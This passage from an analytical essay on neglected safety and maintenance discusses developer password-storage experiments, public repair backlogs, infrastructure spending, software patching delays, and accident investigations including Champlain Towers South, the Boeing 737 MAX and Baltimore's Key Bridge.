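Programmers who build a website's registration page have to decide how to store passwords. The usual protection is to run each password through a hash function and store only the resulting string, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password stops a thief from cracking many of them with one precomputed table. A deliberately slow hash function also limits how fast a thief can guess. Programmers can do all of this with free software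 in a few lines of code.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, paid 40 computer science students €100 each to program user registration for a social network. They told half to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 achieved at least some security. Two of the other 20 tried, and neither finished.

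Fifteen of the 28 students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up with a sports photo-sharing site and hiring freelancers to finish its registration page. They offered the freelancers either €100 or €200, and told them it was research only after the work was done. One of the 43 freelancers who submitted usable work had suspected a study, and the researchers left him out of the statistics.

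| Participants | Secure first version without an instruction | Secure first version with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers offered €100 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| Freelancers offered €200 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 12 |

Altogether, 4 of 21 freelancers stored passwords securely without being told to, and 13 of 21 did so when told. The instruction had a statistically significant effect, but the groups were small. It made the odds of secure storage about 6.5 times as high, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 37. The code given to the first 17 freelancers accidentally loaded two security libraries, but none of those without the instruction acted on this clue. The counts here come from the original version of the paper. Readers who need exact counts can check the corrigendum that the publisher has since issued.

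The test for "secure" was also lenient. Five of the 13 freelancers who passed it after getting an instruction used MD5, an outdated hash function, without any salt. If only deliberately slow methods count as secure, 6 of 21 freelancers passed with an instruction and 2 of 21 passed without one, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The instruction clearly got more freelancers to try hashing, but it is uncertain whether it got many more of them to do it well.

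Six of the 20 freelancers offered €100 produced a secure first version, compared with 11 of the 22 offered €200. This difference was not significant, but the experiment could detect only large effects, so higher pay could still make a useful difference.

In *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), 36 company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers. An explicit instruction still had a significant effect on them. Knowing they were in a study might have made these developers more careful, though *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the freelancer experiment and found that telling freelancers they were in a study had no large effect.

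In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) had 138 developers write code to store a password. They asked half of them to specify first how the code should behave, which improved security only slightly. Developers often failed to store the password securely even though they felt confident and had considered an appropriate range of threats. Researchers have since run comparable tests on AI coding agents.

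### The client who did not ask

How securely the developers handled passwords depended heavily on whether the client asked for security. A single request for it raised the number of secure first versions from 4 to 13 of 21. At least ten freelancers said that security belonged in the task description, although three of them had received an instruction about it. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that real clients without a technical background rarely ask for security and ask for working features instead.

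Many of the freelance developers evidently knew that password storage needs special care, or could quickly find out, but a client may not know this. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers asked, 12 then submitted a version that hashed the passwords. The median response time was just over three hours. One freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and finished it in ten minutes, but used unsalted MD5. Another asked for €20 more.

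Suppose the site has 1,000 users and each would suffer €10 worth of trouble if a thief could read the stolen passwords. The total loss would be €10,000, so paying that €20 is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points over the site's life. The user figures are invented, but the threshold is low enough that most sites holding real passwords would probably exceed it.

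Some of the bad code came from ordinary error. Eight freelancers used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back. One of them thought the result was "very tough to decrypt". A web search would have corrected this mistake, so it could still count as neglect under the definition used here. A clearer case of neglect is a freelancer who knew that Base64 was the wrong technique and submitted it anyway, despite the instruction to store passwords securely.

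Developers also had little financial reason to do better. The researchers deliberately acted like a client who knew nothing about security, and accepted anything that looked hashed. A freelancer who spent an extra day on strong protection would have earned no more than one who spent ten minutes on MD5. As in a market for lemons, the client couldn't see the quality and so didn't pay for it.

Freelancers seem to have expected security to take extra time. When offered €100, 11 of 31 accepted the job if it mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 if it did not. At €200, the figures were 14 of 20 and 11 of 14. Some developers who disliked security work may have turned down the job that mentioned it, in which case the main comparison would overstate the instruction's effect.

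The designers of programming tools could have prevented much of the trouble. Half the students used Spring, a framework with ready-made secure storage. Nearly all the students who used its storage feature scored 6 on a 7-point scale, but those without a security instruction left it unused. If the framework had stored passwords securely by default, those students would have had to do extra work to make them insecure. Warnings inside the tools can also help. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorski and colleagues in which 73% of the developers who received a security warning with advice improved their insecure code.

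The client, the developer and the toolmaker could each have secured the passwords with little effort, and each could expect one of the others to do it. The experiment is good evidence that people neglect easy protections in this situation, but it does not show that developers care less about security than the people who hire them.

### Paying for protection

Outcome bias also affects decisions people have yet to make, and can lead them to spend too much. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2019) found that people will pay more to raise their chance of success from 80% to 90% than from 10% to 20%. With a $50 prize, either improvement is worth $5 on average. Lewis and Simmons argue that people expect to feel best about a decision when they go on to succeed, even if they would have succeeded anyway, and success is much more likely at 90% than at 20%.

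This bias should work against a general tendency towards neglect, because airliners and power grids already work nearly all the time and people should be eager to pay for a little more reliability. It would do the most damage in systems already in poor condition. A manager with this bias would rather improve a good plant than start rescuing a bad one, even when the money would do equal good in either. That would strengthen the loop Repenning and Sterman described, in which well-kept plants get better and neglected ones get worse. However, the experiment was about chances of success in general, and only a study of real maintenance budgets could show whether managers behave like this.

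Insurance experiments provide a more exact test because the experimenter knows what a policy is worth. Cover against a 1% chance of losing $100 is worth $1 on average. A cautious person should pay slightly more, and a standard approximation for the extra amount is

p(1 − p)L² / 2W,

where p is the chance of loss, L is the loss and W is the person's wealth. (The formula assumes that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor.) For someone with $50,000, the extra comes to about a tenth of a cent. Anyone who pays $3 for this policy is therefore buying too much protection, and anyone who refuses it at 50 cents is buying too little.

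Laboratory results for rare losses conflict. Some participants refuse insurance altogether, and others pay several times the expected loss. An average can hide both mistakes. If half of a group spends nothing on a policy worth $1 and the other half spends $2, average spending is right, but half the group has no protection. Under the direction test, this would count as scattered error because neither mistake is more common. Many people would still be unprotected, since one owner's excessive precautions don't protect another owner's bridge.

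People preparing for a real hazard also have to interpret forecasts and advice, which a simple insurance choice leaves out. To study this, Meyer, Broad and colleagues (2013) built a web-based simulation called Stormview, described in *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response*. Participants follow an approaching hurricane through various media, hear what neighbours think and say what protective action they intend to take. Researchers can change the information and see whether intentions change with it. Participants don't have to carry out or pay for the protection they choose, so the simulation may overstate how much people would really do.

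### Higher stakes, groups and long delays

People also judge by outcomes in professional football, even though the stakes are high and clubs have plenty of data on performance. *Outcome bias in managerial decisions* (van Ours, 2026) examined managers whom clubs in Europe's five major leagues replaced mid-season between 2017/18 and 2024/25. Clubs tended to react more to recent results than to the team's underlying performance. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches overreacted to the losses by marking players down sharply, and player turnover tripled.

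Outcome bias evidently persists even when the stakes are high and the managers are professionals. In football, though, it takes the form of overreaction to failure. A power company with the same habit might spend too little on safety until an accident happens, then too much. Football clubs also see results every week, while a plant can go decades without a disaster, so its managers get far fewer chances to learn that they have mistaken luck for safety.

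Most of the experiments also test people deciding alone, and Dillon notes that group decisions after near misses still need study. Groups could do better or worse than individuals. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-two chance of recognising a near miss, all three would overlook it only one time in eight. But if they share a bias, or have the same boss who wants good news, their judgments are not independent and they could all overlook the same event.

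Upkeep is even harder to study in a laboratory, because the harm from skipping it can take years to appear. The freelancers finished their task in about three days on average and never had to maintain the site. DuPont's maintenance game included such a delay, but its purpose was to teach staff about the capability trap, and its players could not change jobs before the harm appeared.

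## Measurements of spending, repair backlogs and financial pressure

Maintenance accounts record long delays, which laboratory experiments leave out. The U.S. Treasury's *Required Supplementary Information* (2026) reports that the American federal government had put off $390.6 billion of upkeep on its own property by the end of September 2025, up from $369.6 billion a year earlier. British public buildings had a maintenance backlog of at least £49 billion in October 2024. These sums show that owners postpone a great deal of work, but they do not measure how much of it is neglect.

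### How officials compute a backlog

The U.S. Treasury defines deferred maintenance as the estimated cost of bringing government property to an acceptable condition. An agency usually inspects its buildings, lists the defects and adds up the price of fixing them. Suppose an office block needs a $3 million roof, $1 million of work on its lifts and $500,000 of repainting, for a total backlog of $4.5 million. That figure can change even if the building's condition doesn't. If the agency decides that shabby paint is acceptable, the backlog drops to $4 million, and if it then adds 20% for design fees, the backlog rises to $4.8 million.

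Changes in what agencies count have altered their reported repair backlogs. *Federal Real Property* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes several examples. The Interior Department's reported backlog rose 40% in one year, to $30.9 billion, partly because the National Park Service began to count design, compliance and construction management. The General Services Administration (GSA), landlord to many federal agencies, reported no backlog in 2011 and $1.5 billion in 2012, after an accounting board clarified that deferred repairs counted as well as deferred maintenance.

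GSA put its deferred maintenance for 2022 at $3.1 billion. Marroni (2026) told Congress in *Federal Real Property* that the figure had reached about $26 billion by December 2025. Three months later, the Public Buildings Reform Board, an independent federal body, put it at about $50 billion in *Deferred Maintenance in GSA's Portfolio* (2026). Most of the increase from $3.1 billion to $26 billion must come from a different way of counting, because buildings do not deteriorate that much in three years. The $50 billion estimate is based on a sample of 11 buildings, according to the National Law Review's *PBRB Identifies Deferred Maintenance Liabilities Across GSA Portfolio*.

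Rising prices also enlarge a backlog. GAO estimated that maintenance costing $740,000 in 2017 cost $1 million in 2022. At that rate, the federal backlog of $170 billion in 2017 would have grown to about $230 billion by 2022 even if the list of repairs had not changed. The backlog reached $370 billion in 2024, more than double the 2017 figure, although GAO has long doubted the reliability of federal property data. In 2025, GAO added the condition of federal buildings to its list of high-risk problems.

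Some postponed work should stay postponed. Managers at the Hoover Dam put off maintaining the spillway gates because the reservoir had fallen so far that they were unlikely to need the gates in the foreseeable future. Brookhaven National Laboratory did only essential work on a retired steam plant that it planned to demolish. The postponed work at both sites would fail the cost test, but GAO found that agencies' totals did not separate such work from repairs that matter. The American federal backlog therefore shows that agencies spent less than they needed to meet a chosen standard of condition, but not how much of that shortfall is neglect.

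### What waiting costs

Britain's figures have similar faults. The £49 billion comes from *Maintaining public service facilities* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. Military property, schools and the National Health Service (NHS) account for 88% of it. The Ministry of Defence included work it would need over the next ten years, which inflates the total, while the British Library included only critical and urgent repairs. The figure for schools was based on surveys from 2017 to 2019.

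The NHS's repair backlog, which it publishes every year, grew from £5.6 billion in 2014-15 to £13.8 billion in 2023-24, after adjustment for inflation. It has since reached £17.3 billion, according to The King's Fund (2026), a health think tank. Building and infrastructure failures disrupted clinical services about 5,400 times a year in the five years to 2023-24. The NHS Alliance (2026) reports that such incidents more recently rose by over 60% in a year, and that repairs the NHS classes as high or significant risk make up well over half the backlog.

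The strongest evidence that this is too little spending is the Cabinet Office's estimate that putting off backlog work can multiply its cost by more than 1.5 over two to four years. That is growth of at least 11% a year over four years, or 22% a year over two. Both rates are higher than the 8% interest in the earlier repair example, so an owner who will have to do the work eventually loses money by waiting, even if nothing breaks.

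This reasoning does not apply to a building that the owner will soon sell or demolish. Also, "can multiply" describes a possible outcome for a repair, which may be worse than the average outcome. GSA's experience provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Marroni reported that 13 of the 17 major repair projects in GSA's 2024 budget request had appeared in earlier requests, and that their combined cost had risen by $300 million. Ordinary inflation must account for some of that increase.

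Individual buildings can be more informative than totals. Managers of the Washington National Record Center in Maryland had sought repair money for more than fifteen years. In 2012 they patched its leaking roof with a temporary membrane, which wore out. Mould from the leaks cost the government about $1.3 million in 2019. Working out whether the delay cost more than it saved would also require the price of a timely repair and the likelihood of further damage.

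Prisons in England and Wales lost over 4,100 cells to dilapidation after 2010, more than the two newest prisons hold combined. The prison service was building new places while old ones fell out of use, which wastes money if repairing a cell costs less than building one. The National Audit Office concluded that the service had prioritised new property over maintaining what it had.

### Why the money does not arrive

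Officials most often attribute repair backlogs to a shortage of money, and they are partly right. Maintenance funding at four large American civilian agencies stayed roughly constant from 2017 to 2022 while prices rose. But the General Services Administration (GSA) has money it may not spend, because Congress limits how much of the rent from its tenants it can use. Between 2011 and 2025, Congress withheld permission to spend about $14.9 billion that GSA had requested, mostly for construction and repairs. By the end of that period, the fund that holds the rent contained $10.6 billion that GSA could not spend.

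The Department of Defense requests less money for upkeep than its own model estimates its facilities need each year, based on their size, location and other factors. According to GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026), the department aims to fund 90% of the estimated need, the armed services fund about 80%, and the maintenance backlog has reached $285 billion on facilities worth $2.6 trillion. Military Times' *Some military barracks ‘chronically neglected’ due to $285 billion in maintenance backlogs* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps cut its requests from 80% to 40% of the estimated need over five years so that it could restore and modernise more buildings.

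Renewing a worn-out barracks can be a better use of money than patching it, so 40% is not automatically worse than 80%. But the department can be faulted for not fully working out the risks of falling short, since a risk assessment costs very little compared with $285 billion. Until someone does one, the department is deliberately keeping spending low without knowing whether it is too low.

British departments have sometimes had money for maintenance but not spent it on that. The health department moved £4.3 billion from its investment budget to day-to-day spending between 2014-15 and 2018-19, partly to help NHS providers whose finances had worsened. This looks like the capability trap, though the spending also paid for patients' care. The culture department underspent the capital budget of its museums and galleries every year for a decade, by £277 million in total, partly because projects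 were delayed and managers could not switch the money reserved for them to repairs. Public bodies also lose any money they have not spent by the end of the year, which encourages them to choose small, quick jobs.

Ownership also affects upkeep. Inside Housing's *MoD’s ‘disastrous’ military housing deal cost taxpayer £14.5bn, says NAO report* describes auditors' findings that the Ministry of Defence had little financial incentive to improve its family housing after selling it in 1996 and leasing it back. The ministry did only the maintenance needed for safety and legal compliance, and the homes deteriorated. This fits the prediction that owners and tenants skimp on upkeep when someone else gets the gains or bears the losses.

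Ministers have since blamed the state of NHS buildings on years of neglect. The UK government's *10 Year Capital Plan to rebuild NHS* commits at least £6.75 billion over nine years, or £750 million a year, to repairing hospitals and tackling the backlog. The backlog grew by £1.4 billion in the latest year, from the £15.9 billion reported in The King's Fund's *Another year, another leak*. The plan will not shrink the backlog unless other spending slows that growth.

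### Roads, bridges and the engineers' estimate

The best-known figure for American infrastructure, a projected $3.7 trillion gap in investment, is larger than any of these and measures something different. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) announced it in *Up from an overall grade of ‘C-‘ in 2021* (2025), along with a C for the country's infrastructure, the highest grade since the society's report cards began in 1998. Many of the society's members design or supervise construction, so they stand to gain if governments believe the projection.

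ASCE estimates what it would cost to bring each kind of infrastructure into good repair over ten years, then subtracts the investment it expects. For ports and inland waterways, ASCE's *Investment Pays* (2025) puts the need at $45 billion and expected investment at $32 billion, leaving a gap of $13 billion. Across all categories, the need is $9.1 trillion and the gap is $3.7 trillion. Good repair means a B grade, according to ENR's *US Infrastructure Grade Improves to a C on ASCE Report Card*, and the gap would be smaller with a lower target grade. The gap does not show whether moving from C to B is worth $3.7 trillion. It widened from $2.59 trillion over four years in which the grade improved, so it is a poor guide to whether infrastructure is getting worse.

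The economists Duranton, Nagpal and Turner examined physical condition and found that most American transport infrastructure, probably with the exception of subways, is not deteriorating. Over about a generation, the condition of the Interstate highways improved steadily while traffic roughly doubled. The condition of bridges stayed about the same. The economists conclude that the evidence supports a careful look at how money is divided between kinds of transport, but not massive new spending.

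In earlier work Turner proposed that anyone who wants a large increase in maintenance should first show that current spending fails to keep up with depreciation. This is sensible, though Governing notes that the analysis covered only Interstates, buses and urban rail cars. Keeping up with depreciation is also a different standard from the cost test. If twice as many drivers use a road, smoothing it brings about twice the benefit, so it may now be worth keeping the road in better condition than before. A bridge whose condition has stayed the same could also have been maintained more than it needed to be from the start. Still, if upkeep were generally neglected, the Interstates should have been in worse condition after a generation, and they were not.

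### Voters and disaster preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as work to reduce flood damage. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending in their county but not for preparedness spending.

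Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending with later disaster damage and estimated that each dollar spent prevented about $15 of future damage. If that is even roughly right, the government was spending too little on preparedness. A president who wanted votes had a reason to keep underspending, because people know when they have received relief but may never learn that preparedness spending kept their house from flooding.

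The $15 figure is less certain than the direction of the finding, because counties that receive preparedness money differ from those that do not, and a few enormous disasters account for much of the damage in any period. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2019) used engineering models of the damage that particular projects prevent and estimated a lower saving of $6 per dollar of federal mitigation grants. Both figures are averages, so if officials choose the best projects first, the next dollar will save less than the last. But an average of $6 leaves a good deal of room before an extra dollar saves only a dollar. These estimates are among the better evidence of real underspending, though they cover one kind of protection in one country.

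### Companies short of cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw compared American companies' finances with their workplace injury rates. Injuries rose with debt and when cash flow fell unexpectedly, and they declined when cash flow rose.

Badly run firms might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety. One came from a 2004 law that temporarily let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. A firm that gained from it had more money to spend, but its machines and managers were the same as before.

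The break-even rule suggests why cash matters. In the earlier example, with interest at 8%, the repair was worth making if the yearly chance of failure was above about 0.05%. A firm that can borrow only at 20% will wait until the chance is above 0.13%, even if it bears the whole loss. Between those two figures, waiting makes sense for the firm but costs society as a whole more than it saves. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. This suggests that shareholders lose from the injuries too, although poor management could both lower a firm's value and raise its injury rate.

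*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) examines the pressure on managers to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury and illness rates were about 5–15% higher in companies that just met or barely beat the forecast than in companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. This pattern is evidence against the explanation that struggling companies are simply more dangerous, because the companies that missed their forecasts should then have had the most injuries.

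Caskey and Ozel found signs that managers had increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance. The link was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums responded more to its injury claims. An analyst's forecast doesn't affect how dangerous a machine is, so safety that varies with the forecast is unlikely to be at the right level every time. But neither study compares the injuries with the cost of preventing them, and a company that had been overspending on safety could cut back and still be spending enough. Most of the injuries were also ordinary workplace ones, so the findings don't establish whether the same companies skimp on defences against explosions.

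### Plans that cost more than promised

Planners decide much of a system's protection before construction starts, and they tend to underestimate the cost. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Costs exceeded the forecast in about nine out of ten projects, by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Their later study, *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), found that rail lines attracted on average about half the forecast number of passengers. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner drew on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

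Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticized the transport findings in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018). They argued that the sample did not represent projects in general, and that measuring from the decision to build, before the design is settled, counts later changes to the project as overruns. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the decision to build is the right starting point because decision-makers rely on the forecast they have then. That reply seems correct for judging whether sponsors knew what they were committing to, but a later baseline is fairer for judging whether builders wasted money.

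The other dispute is over motive. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that planners were deliberately misleading the public, because overruns had not shrunk in 70 years and honest forecasters would have learned from their errors. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls – Deception or Selection?* (2013) that overruns can persist without anyone lying. Suppose ten projects would each cost $100 million, and honest planners estimate half of them at $80 million and half at $120 million. A government that funds the five with the lowest estimates will overrun by 25% on every one. The same will happen next year unless the government corrects for the way it chooses projects.

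None of these figures measures spending on safety or upkeep. When a project runs over budget, some of the extra money may go on protection that the forecast left out. Overruns could still lead to neglect, because testing and buying spare parts come late in a project, when money is running short. Researchers would need itemised budgets to find out how often that happens.

### Software left unpatched

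Delays in installing security updates, a form of upkeep, can be measured to the day because vendors publish the date of each fix. For its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecommunications company Verizon tracked flaws listed in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Thirty days after a fix became available, 85% of the flaws found in organisations' systems were still unfixed. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them, and 8% remained unfixed after a year. Attackers typically began mass attempts to exploit a newly listed flaw within five days.

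The 2025 edition looked at devices on the edge of a network, such as the gateways that let employees connect from home. Attackers can reach these devices directly from the internet. Organisations fully fixed about 54% of the listed flaws in them during the year, taking a median of 32 days.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, so a hospital may reasonably delay a patch to test it before installing it. Suppose an update costs a firm $5,000 in testing and lost working time, and a break-in would cost $1 million. The update is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than half a percentage point. For most firms, the reduction would easily exceed that on a gateway exposed to attackers who are already using the flaw, but it might not on a machine that no outsider can reach. Verizon's figures do not include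 the cost of each fix or the exposure of each machine, so they show slow upkeep overall and probable neglect at the network's edge.

Many of those systems contain open-source software, which anyone may use and alter without paying. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, 2024) estimates its value from records of the packages inside companies' products and websites, and from the cost of the programmers' time needed to write them. Writing the widely used packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

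The ratio largely reflects how many companies share each package. If 2,000 companies use a package that cost $1 million to write, the second method values it at $2 billion. That method assumes that no vendor would write one replacement and sell it to everybody, which would be far cheaper. The estimate therefore shows that a small outlay supports a great deal of use, but not, by itself, that spending on upkeep is too low. Showing that would require comparing the cost of a particular piece of work with its benefits. A $100,000 security review of the shared package would cost the 2,000 companies $50 each, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the average company's expected losses by more than $50. A company paying for the review alone would need to gain at least $100,000 to justify it.

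## Accident investigations and what they can show

Accident investigators interview witnesses, read internal email and test the wreckage, so they can often find out who put off a particular repair and what that person knew, which spending records seldom show. Their reports can help readers determine whether anyone knew of the hazard, what a remedy would have cost and who decided against it.

An official investigation can establish what caused an accident without establishing neglect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, names a probable cause but by law does not assign blame. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) makes recommendations and cannot issue fines. State labour regulators can issue fines, but they have to show that an employer broke a rule. None of these bodies has to compare the burden of a precaution with the loss it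 would prevent, as Judge Hand did with the barge, so applying the cost test usually requires figures from elsewhere.

### Champlain Towers South

At 1:22 a.m. on 24 June 2021, most of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, fell down and killed 98 people. There had been no storm or explosion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released its technical findings five years later, with a final report still to come. It concluded that the collapse began about three weeks before the building fell, when the concrete pool deck broke around a garage column that supported it. The deck broke around a second column about two weeks later. Neighbouring columns carried the extra load until 24 June, when the deck gave way and damaged two joints that held up the tower.

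An independent firm redid the original design calculations for the investigators. According to NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026), parts of the deck as designed had less than half the strength that the building code of the time required. The builders then made the deck weaker than designed by laying the top layer of steel bars about 2 inches below the surface instead of ¾ inch and spacing the bars near columns 20–40% too far apart. Large planters that were not on the drawings added weight. In 1996 and 1997 the owners repaired the leaking, rusting deck and covered it with sand and pavers, which added more weight, but the leaks and corrosion continued.

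Invented figures can illustrate how these faults combined. Suppose a sound deck can carry 2.0 times its everyday load. A design with 60% of the proper strength reduces that to 1.2, and misplaced steel that removes another 10% reduces it to 1.08. If sand and pavers then add 5% to the load, the deck can carry only 1.03 times the new load, and it fails once corrosion removes about 3% of its remaining strength. A properly built deck with the same pavers and corrosion could still carry about 1.85 times its load. Corrosion probably explains why the building fell when it did, in 2021, but NIST attributed most of the missing margin to the original design and construction.

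The owners knew about the corrosion but apparently not about the missing strength. In 2018 the engineering firm Morabito Consultants told them that failed waterproofing had caused major structural damage below the pool deck. They eventually approved about $15 million of repairs, an average of $110,000 for each of the building's 136 flats, but the building fell before workers started on the deck. Owners who believed the deck was sound but gradually rusting would have seen much less reason to rush into such a large bill than owners who knew its true strength. Even prompt repairs might not have saved the building, since the repairs of the 1990s had added weight to it.

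The case against the designers is stronger. They had the building code, a second engineer could have found the shortfall by repeating the calculations, and extra steel and concrete would have cost very little compared with the loss of 98 lives. Even if the original mistake was honest, leaving out a cheap independent check could count as neglect. Responsibility for the changes on site is less clear, because NIST had no records showing whether the design engineer approved them or inspectors saw them.

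The designers and builders also had little to fear from a collapse forty years later. ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026) reports that the companies responsible no longer operate, and that a judge approved a settlement of more than $1 billion. In 2022 Florida required condominium associations to hold enough money for major repairs. Some residents then faced such large bills for overdue work that legislators passed another law to give them more flexibility.

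### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without simulator training. The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed, when one instrument showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow and another showed strong g-forces. It could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could then set it off, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people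 died. Perrow's normal accidents require several small failures to coincide, but in both crashes a false reading from one sensor was enough to make the software repeatedly push the nose down.

Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

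Each aircraft already had two of these sensors, so comparing them required no new hardware. Suppose each gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flying hours. If they fail independently, software that acts only when both agree would act on false readings once in 10 billion hours. The real improvement would be smaller, because a single event such as hitting a flock of birds could damage both. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare the sensors.

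The expensive part of the remedy was a discount it might trigger. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so drawing attention to MCAS as a new function could cost Boeing money. The discount would total $200 million on an order of 200 aircraft, while the crashes and the 20-month grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Unless managers thought the chance of such a disaster was below 1%, the saving was a bad bet even for Boeing's shareholders. Boeing, like the Lima refinery that burned off its butane, neglected a measure that would have paid for itself.

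Boeing's engineers and managers made these design decisions, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The House report found that some of them knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the FAA. Employees in that position have to give a regulator bad news about their own employer's product.

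Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, and several concerned maintenance and reporting rather than Boeing's design. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft the evening before, and that crew switched off the automatic tail movement and landed safely. They did not fully report what had happened, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

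The FAA's own decision after that crash is easier to judge, because the agency could foresee the hazard. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. Grounding the fleet earlier would have been expensive, and the analysts expected a fix before most of that risk arose.

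### The Key Bridge in Baltimore

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. The NTSB traced the blackout to a loose wire that a badly placed label had kept from going fully into its socket. A ship that size has thousands of such connections, so overlooking a loose one may be ordinary error. The state agency that owned the bridge had a simpler hazard to consider, that some ship would eventually lose control near it.

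After a ship brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, killing 35 people, American highway engineers developed a method for estimating the risk of such a collapse. The method, published in 1991, uses the size and number of passing ships, the layout of the channel and the strength of the piers. Federal rules later required it for new bridges, and the engineers' association recommended it for old ones. The Maryland Transportation Authority never applied it to the Key Bridge, which had opened in 1977. In *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), the NTSB did the calculation and found a risk almost 30 times the accepted limit for an important bridge. That limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse a year, so the estimated risk was about 0.3% a year. A bridge with that risk still has an 87% chance of lasting 47 years, as the Key Bridge did.

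The break-even rule gives a rough idea of whether protection was worth buying. Protecting the piers of the Delaware Memorial Bridge recently cost a little over $90 million. At 8% interest, delaying that expense for a year saves about $7.2 million. Maryland first expected a replacement for the Key Bridge to cost about $1.8 billion, which gives a break-even risk of 0.4% a year. It later raised the estimate to as much as $5.2 billion, which lowers the break-even risk to 0.14%. The NTSB's figure of 0.3% lies between the two.

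A full calculation would add the 11-week closure of the port's main channel and the deaths, which come to about $80 million at the roughly $13 million per life that American transport officials use. It would also subtract something, because the new bridge will be better than the old one and barriers do not stop every ship. Protection was probably worth the money, but not by a wide margin.

Failing to assess the risk was a clearer lapse than failing to build the barriers, since an assessment required only traffic records, drawings and some engineers' time. Without one, the authority could not make a reasonable decision about whether to build them. The authority could also have prepared a cheap way to warn people on the bridge. The ship's pilots radioed for help and police stopped traffic in time, but nobody told the road crew. The NTSB concluded that a prompt warning might have given the workers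 time to drive to a part of the bridge that did not collapse.

### The Longview tank

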